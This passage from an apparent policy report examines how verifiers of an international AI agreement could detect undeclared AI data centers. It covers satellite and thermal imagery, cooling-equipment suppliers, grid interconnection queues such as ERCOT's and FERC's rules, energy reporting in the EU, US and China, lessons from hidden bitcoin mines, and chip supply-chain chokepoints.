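Finding known data centers in a set of images is easier than finding unknown ones in a whole country. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of commercial buildings in the United States would produce about 59,000 false alarms, more than 40 times the estimated number of data centers above 10 MW worldwide. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, partly because the buildings can look generic. One pass over a country the size of China would cost more than $140 million at the lowest quoted price of about $15 per square kilometer, though a major power would use its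 own satellites.

Epoch AI's database lists 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing (90 percent confidence interval: 30 to 79 percent). Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, the press or another database before examining images of it, though it has also found unknown sites while studying neighboring ones. Owners of a secret site would try to keep it out of those sources.

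### Watching a site during construction

Satellite images are most useful while a site is being built. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of a 100 MW data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows that builders had not finished laying the foundations. The steelwork did not appear to be nearing completion until August. By then Khazna had moved the date for the first phase to December 2026.

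A verifier could use the same approach on an undeclared site. Over months, analysts can watch workers clear the land, build the shell and then install cooling units and a substation. Images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the builders are planning. After completion, analysts can see much less, and water-cooled chillers may be behind walls.

Scher and Thiergart think cooling equipment may be the key to distinguishing data centers from other industrial buildings, but they think satellite images are unlikely to show which data centers are for AI.

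### Infrared images

A photograph shows that cooling equipment is present, and an infrared image can show whether it is working. Infrared cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, so they also work at night. They can show that a roof, fan or transformer is warmer than its surroundings, but they cannot record what is beneath a roof.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared particularly promising for finding concealed data centers because the heat from chips is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking at how a site's temperature changes through the day. An office cools after people go home, while a data center that runs constantly may stay within a narrow temperature range.

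Low resolution has limited what thermal satellite images can show. Friedland (2025) studied heat from data centers using free data from the American satellite Landsat 8, whose thermal sensor records the ground in squares about 100 meters wide. A 2,000-square-meter building fills only about a fifth of one square.

Newer commercial satellites take much sharper thermal images. SatVu, a British company, launched HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which divides the same building into about 160 squares. The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) reports that, according to SatVu's chief executive, the company's satellites can detect a vehicle where Landsat can detect a building. The US government probably has better thermal satellites, whose images it shares only with its closest intelligence partners.

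SatVu has shown that its images can reveal activity before an official announcement. According to its *First light, real insight* (2026), HotSat-2 imaged the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on April 25, two days before the government announced its first refined products from domestic crude. SatVu is advertising its own product, and a refinery is hotter than a data center, but the example is relevant to checking an owner's claim that a site is idle.

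Satellite Evolution's *SatVu releases first-of-its-kind thermal image revealing true operational activity* (2025) describes a 3.5-meter-resolution image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, that shows its cooling systems and substations. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company, and an infrared image is no better than a transformer's rating at distinguishing such a site from an AI data center.

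A verifier also cannot easily convert a temperature into megawatts. Most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapor, and an infrared camera detects only the small part that surfaces radiate. If the 2,000-square-meter roof of a 10 MW building were 10 degrees Celsius warmer than its surroundings, it would radiate only about 0.12 MW more than a roof at the surrounding temperature, or around 1 percent of the site's heat. An infrared image is therefore better for checking that a site is running than for estimating its power, which is better judged from the size of the cooling equipment.

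### Who makes cooling equipment

Verifiers could also try to find hidden sites through their suppliers. Baker and colleagues list data-center suppliers' public statements and private documents as possible sources of evidence. For cooling equipment, this would mean examining the records of many suppliers that also have many other customers.

The best-known makers of large chillers are Carrier, Trane, Johnson Controls and Daikin. Others include Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Chinese companies such as Midea and Gree. Specialists such as Vertiv and Stulz sell cooling systems designed for data centers. Compressors are the hardest part of a chiller to make. Some of the largest chiller makers build their own, and others buy from companies such as Danfoss in Denmark and Bitzer in Germany. Fewer companies make compressors than chillers, but a compressor supplier, like a maker of transformer steel,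 knows only which factory bought its product.

Barclays analysts estimated in January 2026 that data centers provided about a tenth of sales at Trane, somewhat more at Johnson Controls and about a twentieth at Carrier. Data centers' share of the largest chillers is probably higher, because the companies also sell many other products and services. The other large chillers go to hospitals, airports, universities, factories and office towers, some of which need as much cooling as a small data center.

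There is less public information about lead times for chillers than for transformers. In the mid-2020s, contractors commonly waited about six months to a year for large chillers. That could give a verifier some warning, but much less than the two to three years for a typical large transformer. Manufacturers also make chillers as standard models, so a verifier can learn little about a site from its chiller order.

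Air-cooled chillers are small enough for a buyer to split an order among several dealers. Koopmanschap and Barten put a typical one at a few hundred tons of cooling. A ton is about 3.5 kilowatts, so a 300-ton unit can remove about 1 MW of heat. A 10 MW site would need about ten of them plus spares, and the owner could also take them from closed buildings.

Liquid-cooling equipment reveals more about its user. Few hospitals need to cool a rack that uses 100 kilowatts, so someone who buys dozens of coolant distribution units probably has a dense cluster of computers. Suppliers include Vertiv, Schneider Electric (through Motivair, in which it bought a controlling stake in 2025), nVent and CoolIT. A register of these sales might help identify commercial buyers, but a state could have the units made domestically, since they consist mainly of pumps, pipes, heat exchangers and controls that many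 industrial companies could assemble.

### Chips that need less refrigeration

Data centers may also need fewer chillers in the future, because newer AI chips accept warmer coolant. The building's water must be about 5 degrees Celsius colder than the coolant to absorb its heat, and a dry cooler can typically bring water to within about 8 degrees of the outside air. If the chips need coolant at 20 degrees, the site can therefore do without chillers only when the air is below about 7 degrees. If they accept coolant at 45 degrees, the limit rises to 32 degrees, which many places exceed on only a few days a year.

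NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that the company's Rubin systems could be cooled with 45°C water and that data centers using them would not need water chillers. He was describing what the hardware tolerates, not what operators had installed. Sites in hot climates may still need chillers on the hottest days, and owners may want them for older servers and for equipment that uses cooler air. Stargate Abilene and Colossus, both built for earlier chips, have air-cooled chillers.

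If more operators do without chillers, chiller sales records will become less useful. A data center with no compressors would not appear in a chiller register, whatever its size. It would also need less electricity for cooling, so a transformer of a given size could support more chips.

The outdoor equipment would remain, however, because dry coolers need fans and coils in the open air. A large site would need many of these coolers. An analyst could still count them but would need a separate formula to estimate their capacity, as the mistake at Fairwater shows. Satellite images would therefore keep more of their value than purchase records would.

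### What hiding the heat would require

A violator cannot avoid producing heat and can only change where it goes or what it looks like. Epoch AI argues that the massive chillers protecting billions of dollars' worth of equipment are hard to hide. This is probably right for commercial sites of 100 MW or more, because their owners build for cost and speed and have little reason to pay for concealment.

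A state could accept higher costs to hide a data center's heat. Wasil and colleagues mention underground data centers and cooling systems that release heat into a large body of water. A data center could also stand next to a factory or power station that produces so much heat that the data center's own would attract less attention. Each approach leaves other evidence. Digging takes time and creates spoil that satellites may see, water cooling needs intakes and outlets, and a factory's employees may notice the new building. Analysts could also compare the factory's heat with its reported output.

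Ground sensors might pick up the vibration of compressors and fans, even from an underground site. Koopmanschap and Barten note that such sensors have to be close to the target, so they can help confirm a suspicion but cannot be used to search a country. They also note that damping the vibration could defeat the sensors. A violator with a 1 MW site would not need any of these measures, since its rooftop chiller would look like a hotel's.

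## What do grid connection requests and power records show?

A data center can disguise its cooling, but its electricity has to pass through a utility's meter unless it generates its own power. The utility usually knows about a large site well before it draws any power, because a developer who wants 100 MW has to apply for it, often years ahead. A verifier could use these applications to find data centers before construction starts, and the meter readings to check how much power they use once they are running.

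### From application to first power

An interconnection queue is the list of projects waiting for a grid operator to study and approve their connection. One of the largest belongs to the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of Texas. Senate Bill 6, a Texas law passed in 2025, sets conditions for customers who want 75 MW or more at one site. On March 12, 2026, the state's Public Utility Commission published a draft rule to implement the law (Boldt 2026, *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*). The fees below come from Mondaq's summary of the draft, *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*.

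| Step | What the customer does | What the utility or grid operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Pays a study fee of $100,000 to $300,000 and puts up $50,000 per MW as security | Peak demand, site, applicant, date wanted, control of the land, backup generators |
| Study | Supplies plans for water, gas and permits, and a schedule for starting up in phases | How the site will affect the grid, and which lines and substations need upgrades |
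| Agreement | Signs within 30 days of the study, pays a nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per MW and covers all direct connection costs | Contracted peak demand, and how much money the customer will risk |
| Construction | Builds its side of the connection | Ratings of the main transformers and breakers |
| Energizing | Raises its demand in phases | Actual power use, usually every 15 minutes |

A request for 100 MW would require $5 million in security, which counts toward the later fee. That may discourage a speculator, but it is a small sum for a company buying tens of thousands of AI chips.

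A grid operator does not need to know which chips a site will hold or what they will be used for. It may not know who will use them either, because the applicant is often a developer who plans to rent out the building. Developers also commonly apply through project companies with unfamiliar names and ask utilities to sign nondisclosure agreements. Grid operators generally publish totals by region or type of customer and keep individual requests confidential.

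### How much of the queue is real?

ERCOT had connection requests for 474 GW in August 2026, about 90 percent of it for data centers, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Casper's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (2026) counts more than 1,800 projects and compares the 474 GW with the state's record peak demand of 91 GW. Data centers' share of the requests, about 427 GW, is roughly seven or eight times the average power that all the world's data centers used in 2025, depending on the estimate used.

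Most of these projects will never be built. Thomas Gleeson, chair of the Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). ERCOT's chief executive had already said that he expected less growth than the forecast showed. A developer may ask several utilities for the same 200 MW and build wherever it gets an answer first, so one data center can appear in several queues.

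Nobody has a reliable national count of duplicates, but an Ohio utility's experience gives some idea of how many requests are speculative. AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area, had about 30 GW of data-center requests when state regulators approved new terms in July 2025. Large data centers now have to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they request for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Within a few months, requests had fallen to about 13 GW. Some serious developers may have left because of the price, so the 17 GW drop is an upper estimate of the speculative part.

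Signed contracts are a better guide than connection requests to what will be built. Dominion Energy, which supplies the dense cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, groups its projects by whether they have a contract for engineering work, a contract for construction or a full service agreement, which is the firmest commitment. In September 2025 the three groups totaled about 47 GW.

Power plants have a separate connection queue with a longer history. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that only 13 percent of the generating capacity in connection requests from 2000 to 2019 was operating by the end of 2024. The completion rate for data-center projects may be higher or lower, but a verifier who treated every request as a future site would waste most of their effort.

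### New rules for large loads

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate power transmission, acted on large loads on June 18, 2026. It ordered six regional grid operators to justify their existing rules within 60 days or propose new ones. FERC listed five areas for reform:

- faster and clearer studies of requests
- protection for other customers from the cost of new lines
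- rules for data centers next to power plants
- new kinds of service for customers who can reduce their demand
- joint studies of large loads and the power plants that serve them

ERCOT is not one of the six, because the Texas grid is largely separate from the rest of the country and mostly outside FERC's authority.

For these orders, FERC defines a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026). The definition leaves out data centers that share a site with a power plant, which FERC handles separately. Grid operators may propose other definitions.

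The difference between 50 and 75 MW matters for the training limits discussed earlier. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s needs about 60 MW, so a new site built for it would meet FERC's definition but fall below the Texas threshold. The same run on Rubin GPUs would need 23 MW or less, so a site built for it would fall below both.

Authority over the records is also divided. FERC claims exclusive authority over the transmission study and the cost of upgrading the network, while the states regulate retail sales, according to National Law Review's *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026). A verifier who wanted a site's full history would therefore need cooperation from a grid operator, a utility and perhaps two regulators.

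The operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM, which covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, wants to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). A shared study would put more of the region's large projects on one list. But FERC aims to connect customers faster and divide the costs fairly, and its orders don't require operators to publish the names on that list.

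In Texas, Senate Bill 6 goes further by requiring a large customer to tell its utility whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw the current one. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* notes that the customer may withhold some details. The requirement doesn't cover requests in other states, so a developer also seeking a connection in Ohio need not disclose it.

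The customer must also disclose any backup generators that can supply at least half of its demand, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*. The grid operator wants to know which generators it can call on in an emergency, but the information is also useful to a verifier because a data center with enough generators and fuel could keep running after being cut off from the grid.

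Under Senate Bill 6, ERCOT can pay customers of 75 MW or more to reduce their demand on 24 hours' notice, according to Law360's *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas*. Large loads that connect after 2025 must also accept being cut off when the grid is so short of power that ERCOT orders utilities to disconnect customers. The equipment for this could also help enforce an AI agreement by letting utilities switch off a site after a violation. Utilities would need separate legal authority to do so, because Senate Bill 6 provides for curtailment only in emergencies.

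### Texas halts its own queue

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the Public Utility Commission and ERCOT to audit every data center in ERCOT's connection process and to let none proceed until the audit was finished. ERCOT postponed its first group study of large projects, known as Batch Zero, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026).

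Each project had to state its expected annual and peak electricity use, its on-site generation, its cooling technology, and its owners and controlling interests. A verifier would ask for much the same information, but Abbott wanted it mainly because of the projects' effects on household bills, water and neighbors.

The pause covered fewer projects than the size of the queue suggests. About 300 large data centers could face delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026), while many other projects were outside the order. It exempted areas that ERCOT does not serve, such as El Paso, and projects that bring their own power, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*, so a developer with enough gas turbines could keep building.

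Before the audit, the Public Utility Commission asked 377 data-center firms about their water and power use, and only 28, or about 7 percent, replied. By November 5, companies had answered for 93 percent of the 465 projects in the audit, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. By December 3 the figure was 95 percent. The two surveys differed in scope and in whom they asked, but the most obvious reason for the higher response rate is that the audit came with a threat to deny connection.

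In ERCOT's preliminary findings, developers of 63 percent of medium-size projects could not say whether the projects would supply their own power, and developers of 70 percent could not answer questions about the projects' effect on the community, according to ABC13's *TCEQ resumes data center permits before ordered review is completed*. Many of these projects are probably at too early a stage for the developers to know.

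Companies were also unwilling to make their replies public. ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their energy and water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. By December 3, only six had indicated that they would agree, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT then offered to publish the county instead of the coordinates. It won't release a list of the projects that refuse. An international verifier would probably meet the same reluctance and need to promise confidentiality.

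Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits on September 21. Days later, the state's environmental agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired power projects meant for data centers, according to two campaign groups that Kern cites. Abbott's press secretary denied that the agency had approved any permits. The agency said it suspended the permits, then shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications.

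Abbott lost his reelection bid on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium of her own. Ten days later, his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community effects, and by November 16 the agency was issuing permits again (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. ERCOT had not finished the audit, which it expected to complete by December 10. Hinojosa takes office on January 19.

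Control over grid access gave the state power over developers who needed it, at least for a few months. But a single official ordered the pause, and part of it ended weeks before the audit did. A government that relied on a rival's promise to hold back grid connections would also risk the pause ending early, and would be less likely to see the change coming.

### Energy reports in Europe and the United States

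The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation already require the operator of any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database each year. The reports include the center's owner and location, total energy use, the energy used by computing equipment, water use and reused heat.

A verifier could use such a report to calculate a center's PUE and how heavily its computers were used. Suppose the computers can draw up to 50 MW, and the center reports that over a year they used 350 GWh and the whole site used 420 GWh. Its PUE is 1.2, and its computers drew an average of 40 MW, or 80 percent of their maximum. If its main transformer were rated for 200 MVA, the verifier would have good reason to ask what the extra capacity was for.

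However, the European Commission publishes only totals for each country and the EU as a whole, and treats the figures for individual data centers as confidential. Not all operators reported in the first round. The rules also exempt centers that serve only defense or civil protection, so a government could legally leave out its most sensitive sites.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, gets most of its data from utilities. They report sales by class of customer, such as residential, commercial or industrial, and data centers usually fall into the commercial class along with shops and offices. Very large changes are still visible in state totals. The EIA found that annual commercial electricity use in Virginia rose by about 14 billion kilowatt-hours between 2019 and 2023, equivalent to a constant load of 1.6 GW, and it linked growth in states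 like Virginia to data centers. A 60 MW training run lasting 90 days would use 0.13 billion kilowatt-hours, too little to notice in a state's total.

Collecting data directly from operators has proved harder. In January 2024 the EIA began an emergency survey of commercial cryptocurrency miners. A mining company and a trade group sued, and within weeks the agency agreed to stop the survey and destroy the answers it had received. In 2026 it began testing a survey of data centers in a few regions. The agency can legally require energy data, but the mining case suggests companies will contest a survey if it skips the usual procedure.

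### What outsiders can see in China

China has no public counterpart to ERCOT's queue. Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, supply most of the country and hold the connection records. The Chinese government could therefore easily compile a list of large customers, but foreigners would have to take its word that the list was complete.

Under measures that took effect in June 2023, the developer of a new project that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours a year generally also needs a separate energy-conservation review before construction. Some provincial governments publish their decisions, which can include the company's name, the location and the expected annual energy use. The national "East Data, West Computing" plan also names ten clusters where the government wants large data centers, so analysts can look there first.

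These records can omit the sites that matter most to a verifier. The 2023 measures let projects involving state secrets skip the separate energy report. Reviews also apply only to planned projects, so an existing factory that replaced its machines with servers might never need one.

The Chinese and European thresholds are far lower than the American ones. The table converts each threshold into a number of H100s, using 1.6 kilowatts per chip for a whole site and 1.3 kilowatts per chip for the computing equipment alone.

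| Rule | Threshold | H100s at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | 75 MW peak demand | 47,000 |
| FERC's definition of a large load | 50 MW peak demand | 31,000 |
| EU reporting | 0.5 MW installed computing power | 380 |
| China's energy review | 5 million kWh a year, or 0.57 MW on average | 360 |

### Computing as a flat load

A utility can also look for data centers among its existing customers. Most buildings use more power by day than at night, while a data center runs around the clock. Engineers measure this difference with the load factor, a customer's average demand divided by its peak. If an office tower and a data center both peak at 10 MW, but the tower averages 4 MW and the data center 8 MW, their load factors are 40 and 80 percent.

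Koopmanschap and Barten describe the signature as a high, continuous load that changes little through the day. They also list the other customers that have it:

- Refrigeration: cold-storage warehouses and supermarkets need cooling day and night.
- Telecoms: telephone and internet exchanges run constantly.
- Continuous industry: smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants avoid stopping because restarting is slow or costly.
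- Cryptocurrency mining: the machines earn money only while they run.

At around 10 MW, the power load of a large hospital or university campus can resemble a data center's. At 1 MW, the loads of hotels and supermarkets can too, and by 100 kW a data center's load has no distinguishing pattern.

A verifier could rule out many of these customers by comparing their power use with their buildings. An aluminum smelter is easy to recognize, and a cold store uses more power on hot afternoons. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that satellite images and power records are independent, so a site that looks ordinary from above might still stand out by its electricity use. A warehouse with no visible industry and a steady 10 MW load would be worth inspecting.

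Bitcoin mines are the hardest sites to distinguish from AI data centers. The EIA identified 137 American mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, the same size as a large AI site. One difference is that many miners shut down when electricity is expensive. Riot Platforms, which runs a large mine in Rockdale, Texas, said it earned $31.7 million in credits for using less power in August 2023, more than the value of the bitcoin it mined that month. An AI company has less reason to stop because its chips are costly. But a violator could imitate a miner by pausing its training on a few hot afternoons, and the Texas payments for reducing demand give AI companies a reason to pause openly.

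Ordinary utility meters don't help much in determining whether a site is running large training runs, because their 15-minute readings average out the sharp swings in power use that these runs can cause.

### How governments find hidden miners

Bitcoin mining is the best evidence on how long a banned computing industry can survive on a public grid. China ordered mines to close in the spring and summer of 2021 and declared all cryptocurrency business illegal that September. The University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of mining from the machines' internet addresses. It estimates that China had 46 percent of the world's mining in April 2021, none in July and August, and 22 percent in September.

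The reported zero was probably false. Cambridge suspects that miners at first hid their location behind foreign servers and later became less careful. In October 2025, Luxor, a mining-services company, still put China's share of bitcoin mining at about 14 percent. Miners worldwide were making roughly 1,000 quintillion attempts a second at the calculation that earns bitcoin. At 20 to 30 joules per trillion attempts, the miners in China would have needed 2.8 to 4.2 GW, enough power for well over a million H100s.

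The Chinese authorities may still have been able to find the mines. Reuters reported in 2025 that miners were using cheap surplus power in provinces such as Xinjiang, and enforcement seems to have relaxed. Some local officials also had a financial interest in ignoring the mines. In 2023, a Chinese court sentenced Xiao Yi, the former Communist Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for corruption and abuse of power. He had supported a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity, and had officials conceal this by falsifying statistics and reclassifying the company's power use. A verifier relying on local power records there would have been using false data.

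Other miners hid by keeping each site small. One told CNBC in 2021 that he spread his machines across several sites so that none stood out on the grid, and drew some power directly from small local sources. An AI developer could use local power more easily than it could spread out its machines, because training across scattered sites is less efficient.

Malaysia has had more success, mainly because its hidden miners steal electricity. The energy ministry said that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, lost about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion) to illegal mining at 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025. Tenaga can meter the power entering a neighborhood, add up what the customers there pay for, and search where the two figures differ. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Malaysian teams also used drones to look for unexpected heat and handheld sensors to detect unusual power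 use.

The average loss was about 330,000 ringgit per site. At half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, roughly the commercial price, that would pay for a year of electricity for a 76-kilowatt load. Malaysia has therefore found thousands of sites that are too small for a satellite search to find, though nobody knows how many it missed.

High power use can also be a clue. Kuwait, where electricity is heavily subsidized, raided homes in the Wafra area in 2025 after finding that some used up to 20 times the normal amount of power. The electricity ministry said the area's consumption then fell by 55 percent. Heat alone can mislead. In 2021, police near Birmingham, England, raided a suspected cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected a lot of heat, and found about 100 bitcoin-mining computers.

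A state hiding an AI cluster could avoid most of these mistakes. Miners have to connect to the rest of the bitcoin network, and officials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu used that traffic to trace thousands of internet addresses. A training cluster needs little outside traffic and can work without any. Its owner would also have no reason to steal power, because electricity is a small part of the total cost. A 60 MW run lasting 90 days would use roughly $10 million of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the 37,500 H100s would cost nearly $1 billion at $25,000 each. If the owner paid for the power, Tenaga's comparison would show no missing electricity. The utility might still notice a warehouse drawing 60 MW day and night, but if the government had built the site, it could tell the utility not to investigate.

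## How does this equipment compare with chips as a chokepoint?

Equipment is most useful to a verifier when few companies make it and the suspected violator cannot make it at home. A government can tell its own utility to ignore a suspicious warehouse, but it can't give orders to a foreign supplier, which can refuse a sale or report it. Chips meet these conditions better than anything else in a data center. Among the heavy equipment, only large gas turbines come close.

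### The chip supply chain in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity for advanced processors. Its share is smaller in wider markets. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that TSMC earned 75 percent of all revenue at foundries (factories that make chips for other companies) in the third quarter of 2026, including from older and simpler chips. IDC (2026) forecast a 44 percent share for the year, using a definition that also covers companies making their own chips.

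AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Three companies make it. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), SK Hynix had 50 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent.

The last major step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit. Virtually all high-end AI chips use a TSMC method called CoWoS, according to Epoch AI. TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month this way at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. In March 2026, IDC reported that TSMC had raised its target to 125,000.

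Packaging and memory are better places to count AI chips than the foundry. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12 percent of advanced processor wafers. An inspector at a foundry would have to separate AI processors from phone and laptop chips, while almost everything on a CoWoS line is for AI.

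Foundries in turn depend on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns.

### What changed in 2026

TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 72 to 75 percent in a year. Its technical lead looked less secure because Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometer chips to market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Samsung's share of HBM rose from 15 to 33 percent, mostly by taking share from SK Hynix. A verifier would still need the records of the same three companies.

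China's progress could matter more. The share of the market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, held by CXMT, China's leading memory maker, rose from 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 10 percent a year later. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives CXMT's share as 9 percent in the third quarter and reports a forecast that it will keep falling as Korean makers ship a new generation of HBM. CXMT does not appear in Counterpoint Research's HBM figures.

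*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China had begun producing its own immersion deep-ultraviolet machines. These are a generation behind EUV, but a chipmaker can use them for fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, which costs more and ruins more chips. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

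China cannot buy EUV machines from ASML, and China's own prototype has not made any chips. In the autumn, a startup called Langdao Silex exhibited a 15-watt EUV light source but did not switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* cites an estimate that the company needs three to five more years to commercialize it, and notes that a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. Jo (2026) reached a similar judgment in October in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

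### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that known companies own 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Owners* converts each type of chip by its speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so a million of Google's TPUv7 processors count as 2.3 million.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes more than 70 percent of the total to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share grew from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so by that measure ownership is becoming more concentrated. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in processors it designed itself. The 29 percent held by others is still nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies have just over 5 percent of the total.

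Nobody followed these chips from the factory to a building. Epoch AI starts with the chip sellers' revenue and divides it among buyers using analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending. The result has several gaps that matter to a verifier:

- Location: the data give a company's nationality but not where it keeps its chips.
- Chips in transit: sellers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating.
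- Smuggling: the Chinese total omits smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024. If all of them were H100s, they could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a month at 35 percent utilization.
- Users: most of the leading AI developers rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of which belonged to cloud companies.

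The last gap resembles the problem with utility-owned transformers, because in both cases the verifier needs the owner's customer records. The chip data are still much better than anything available for transformers.

### Chips and equipment compared

The table rates each input on the five tests. "Strong" means useful to a verifier. Shares of sales are for all data centers, except in the chip column.

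| | AI chips | Large transformers | Switchgear | Heavy-duty turbines | Chillers | Grid connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Strong | Fair | Strong | Weak | Weak | Fair |
| Concentration | Strong | Weak | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong, but only locally |
| Traceability | Fair | Fair | Weak | Fair | Weak | Strong |
| Specificity | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Fair |
| Durability | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak | Strong |
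| Top makers' share | TSMC about 90% of advanced processors; three firms make all HBM | Unclear; over 260 makers | Unclear; many makers | Three firms have most of the market | Unclear; four best-known firms | One utility for most sites |
| AI or data-center share of sales | Nearly all | Under 3% | Unclear | 22–25% of GE Vernova's commitments | About 5–10% at the big makers | About 90% of requests in Texas |
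| Service life | 5–6 years | 40–50 years | 30–40 years | 20–30 years | 15–25 years | As long as the site operates |
| Time to build a factory | 3–4 years | 3–4 years | 1–3 years | 2–4 years | 1–2 years | Not applicable |

Most of the service lives and factory times are rough industry norms. The service life for chips is the period over which large cloud companies usually spread the cost of their servers, but the chips can work for longer.

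Every AI data center needs AI chips, and every large site needs breakers. The other inputs have substitutes, such as smaller transformers, on-site generators, piston engines and dry coolers.

Only chips and turbines come from a few companies worldwide. A utility has a monopoly in its own area, so its records are nearly complete, but the monopoly gives a foreign government no leverage. Transformers are a weak chokepoint despite their long waiting times, because a buyer refused by one maker can try more than 250 others.

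Grid connections are the easiest to trace because they can't move. Chips are only moderately traceable, since the maker knows its first customer but a few people can load a server into a van. Large transformers and turbines are much harder to move, but a transformer's records may lead only to a utility, and Siemens lost track of four turbines. Switchgear and chillers pass through many dealers, which makes tracing harder.

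Chips' biggest advantage over this equipment is that they are more specific to AI. A verifier who finds a shipment of HBM knows that it is for AI or something closely related, whereas a transformer order could come from almost any large user or supplier of electricity. Large grid requests fall in between, because most come from data centers but you can't tell from the applications whether the computing is for AI.

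Most of the inputs have fair durability as chokepoints, for different reasons. Chinese chip production could weaken chip tracking. Transformers, switchgear and turbines change slowly, but a prohibited training run will need less of this equipment as chips and training methods improve. Grid operators will always have to approve large new loads, but as power needs fall, more violators will be too small to need approval.

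Owners replace AI chips so often that a register of new sales would cover most of the computing in use within several years. A register of new transformers would take decades to cover most of those in use, because transformers last much longer. In Yao and Dvorkin's optimistic case, fewer than one transformer in a thousand fails in its first ten years, so one that a violator bought just before the register opened would almost certainly still work a decade later. A violator could also keep old chips running, but would need more chips and more power to match rivals with new ones.

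To compete in chipmaking, a newcomer needs expertise as well as a factory. TSMC's first plant in Arizona took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, and TSMC already knew how to make the chips. A company starting from nothing would need much longer. Newcomers to large turbines would also need much longer than experienced manufacturers, but newcomers to transformers or chillers would not.

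### Which governments could withhold or report equipment?

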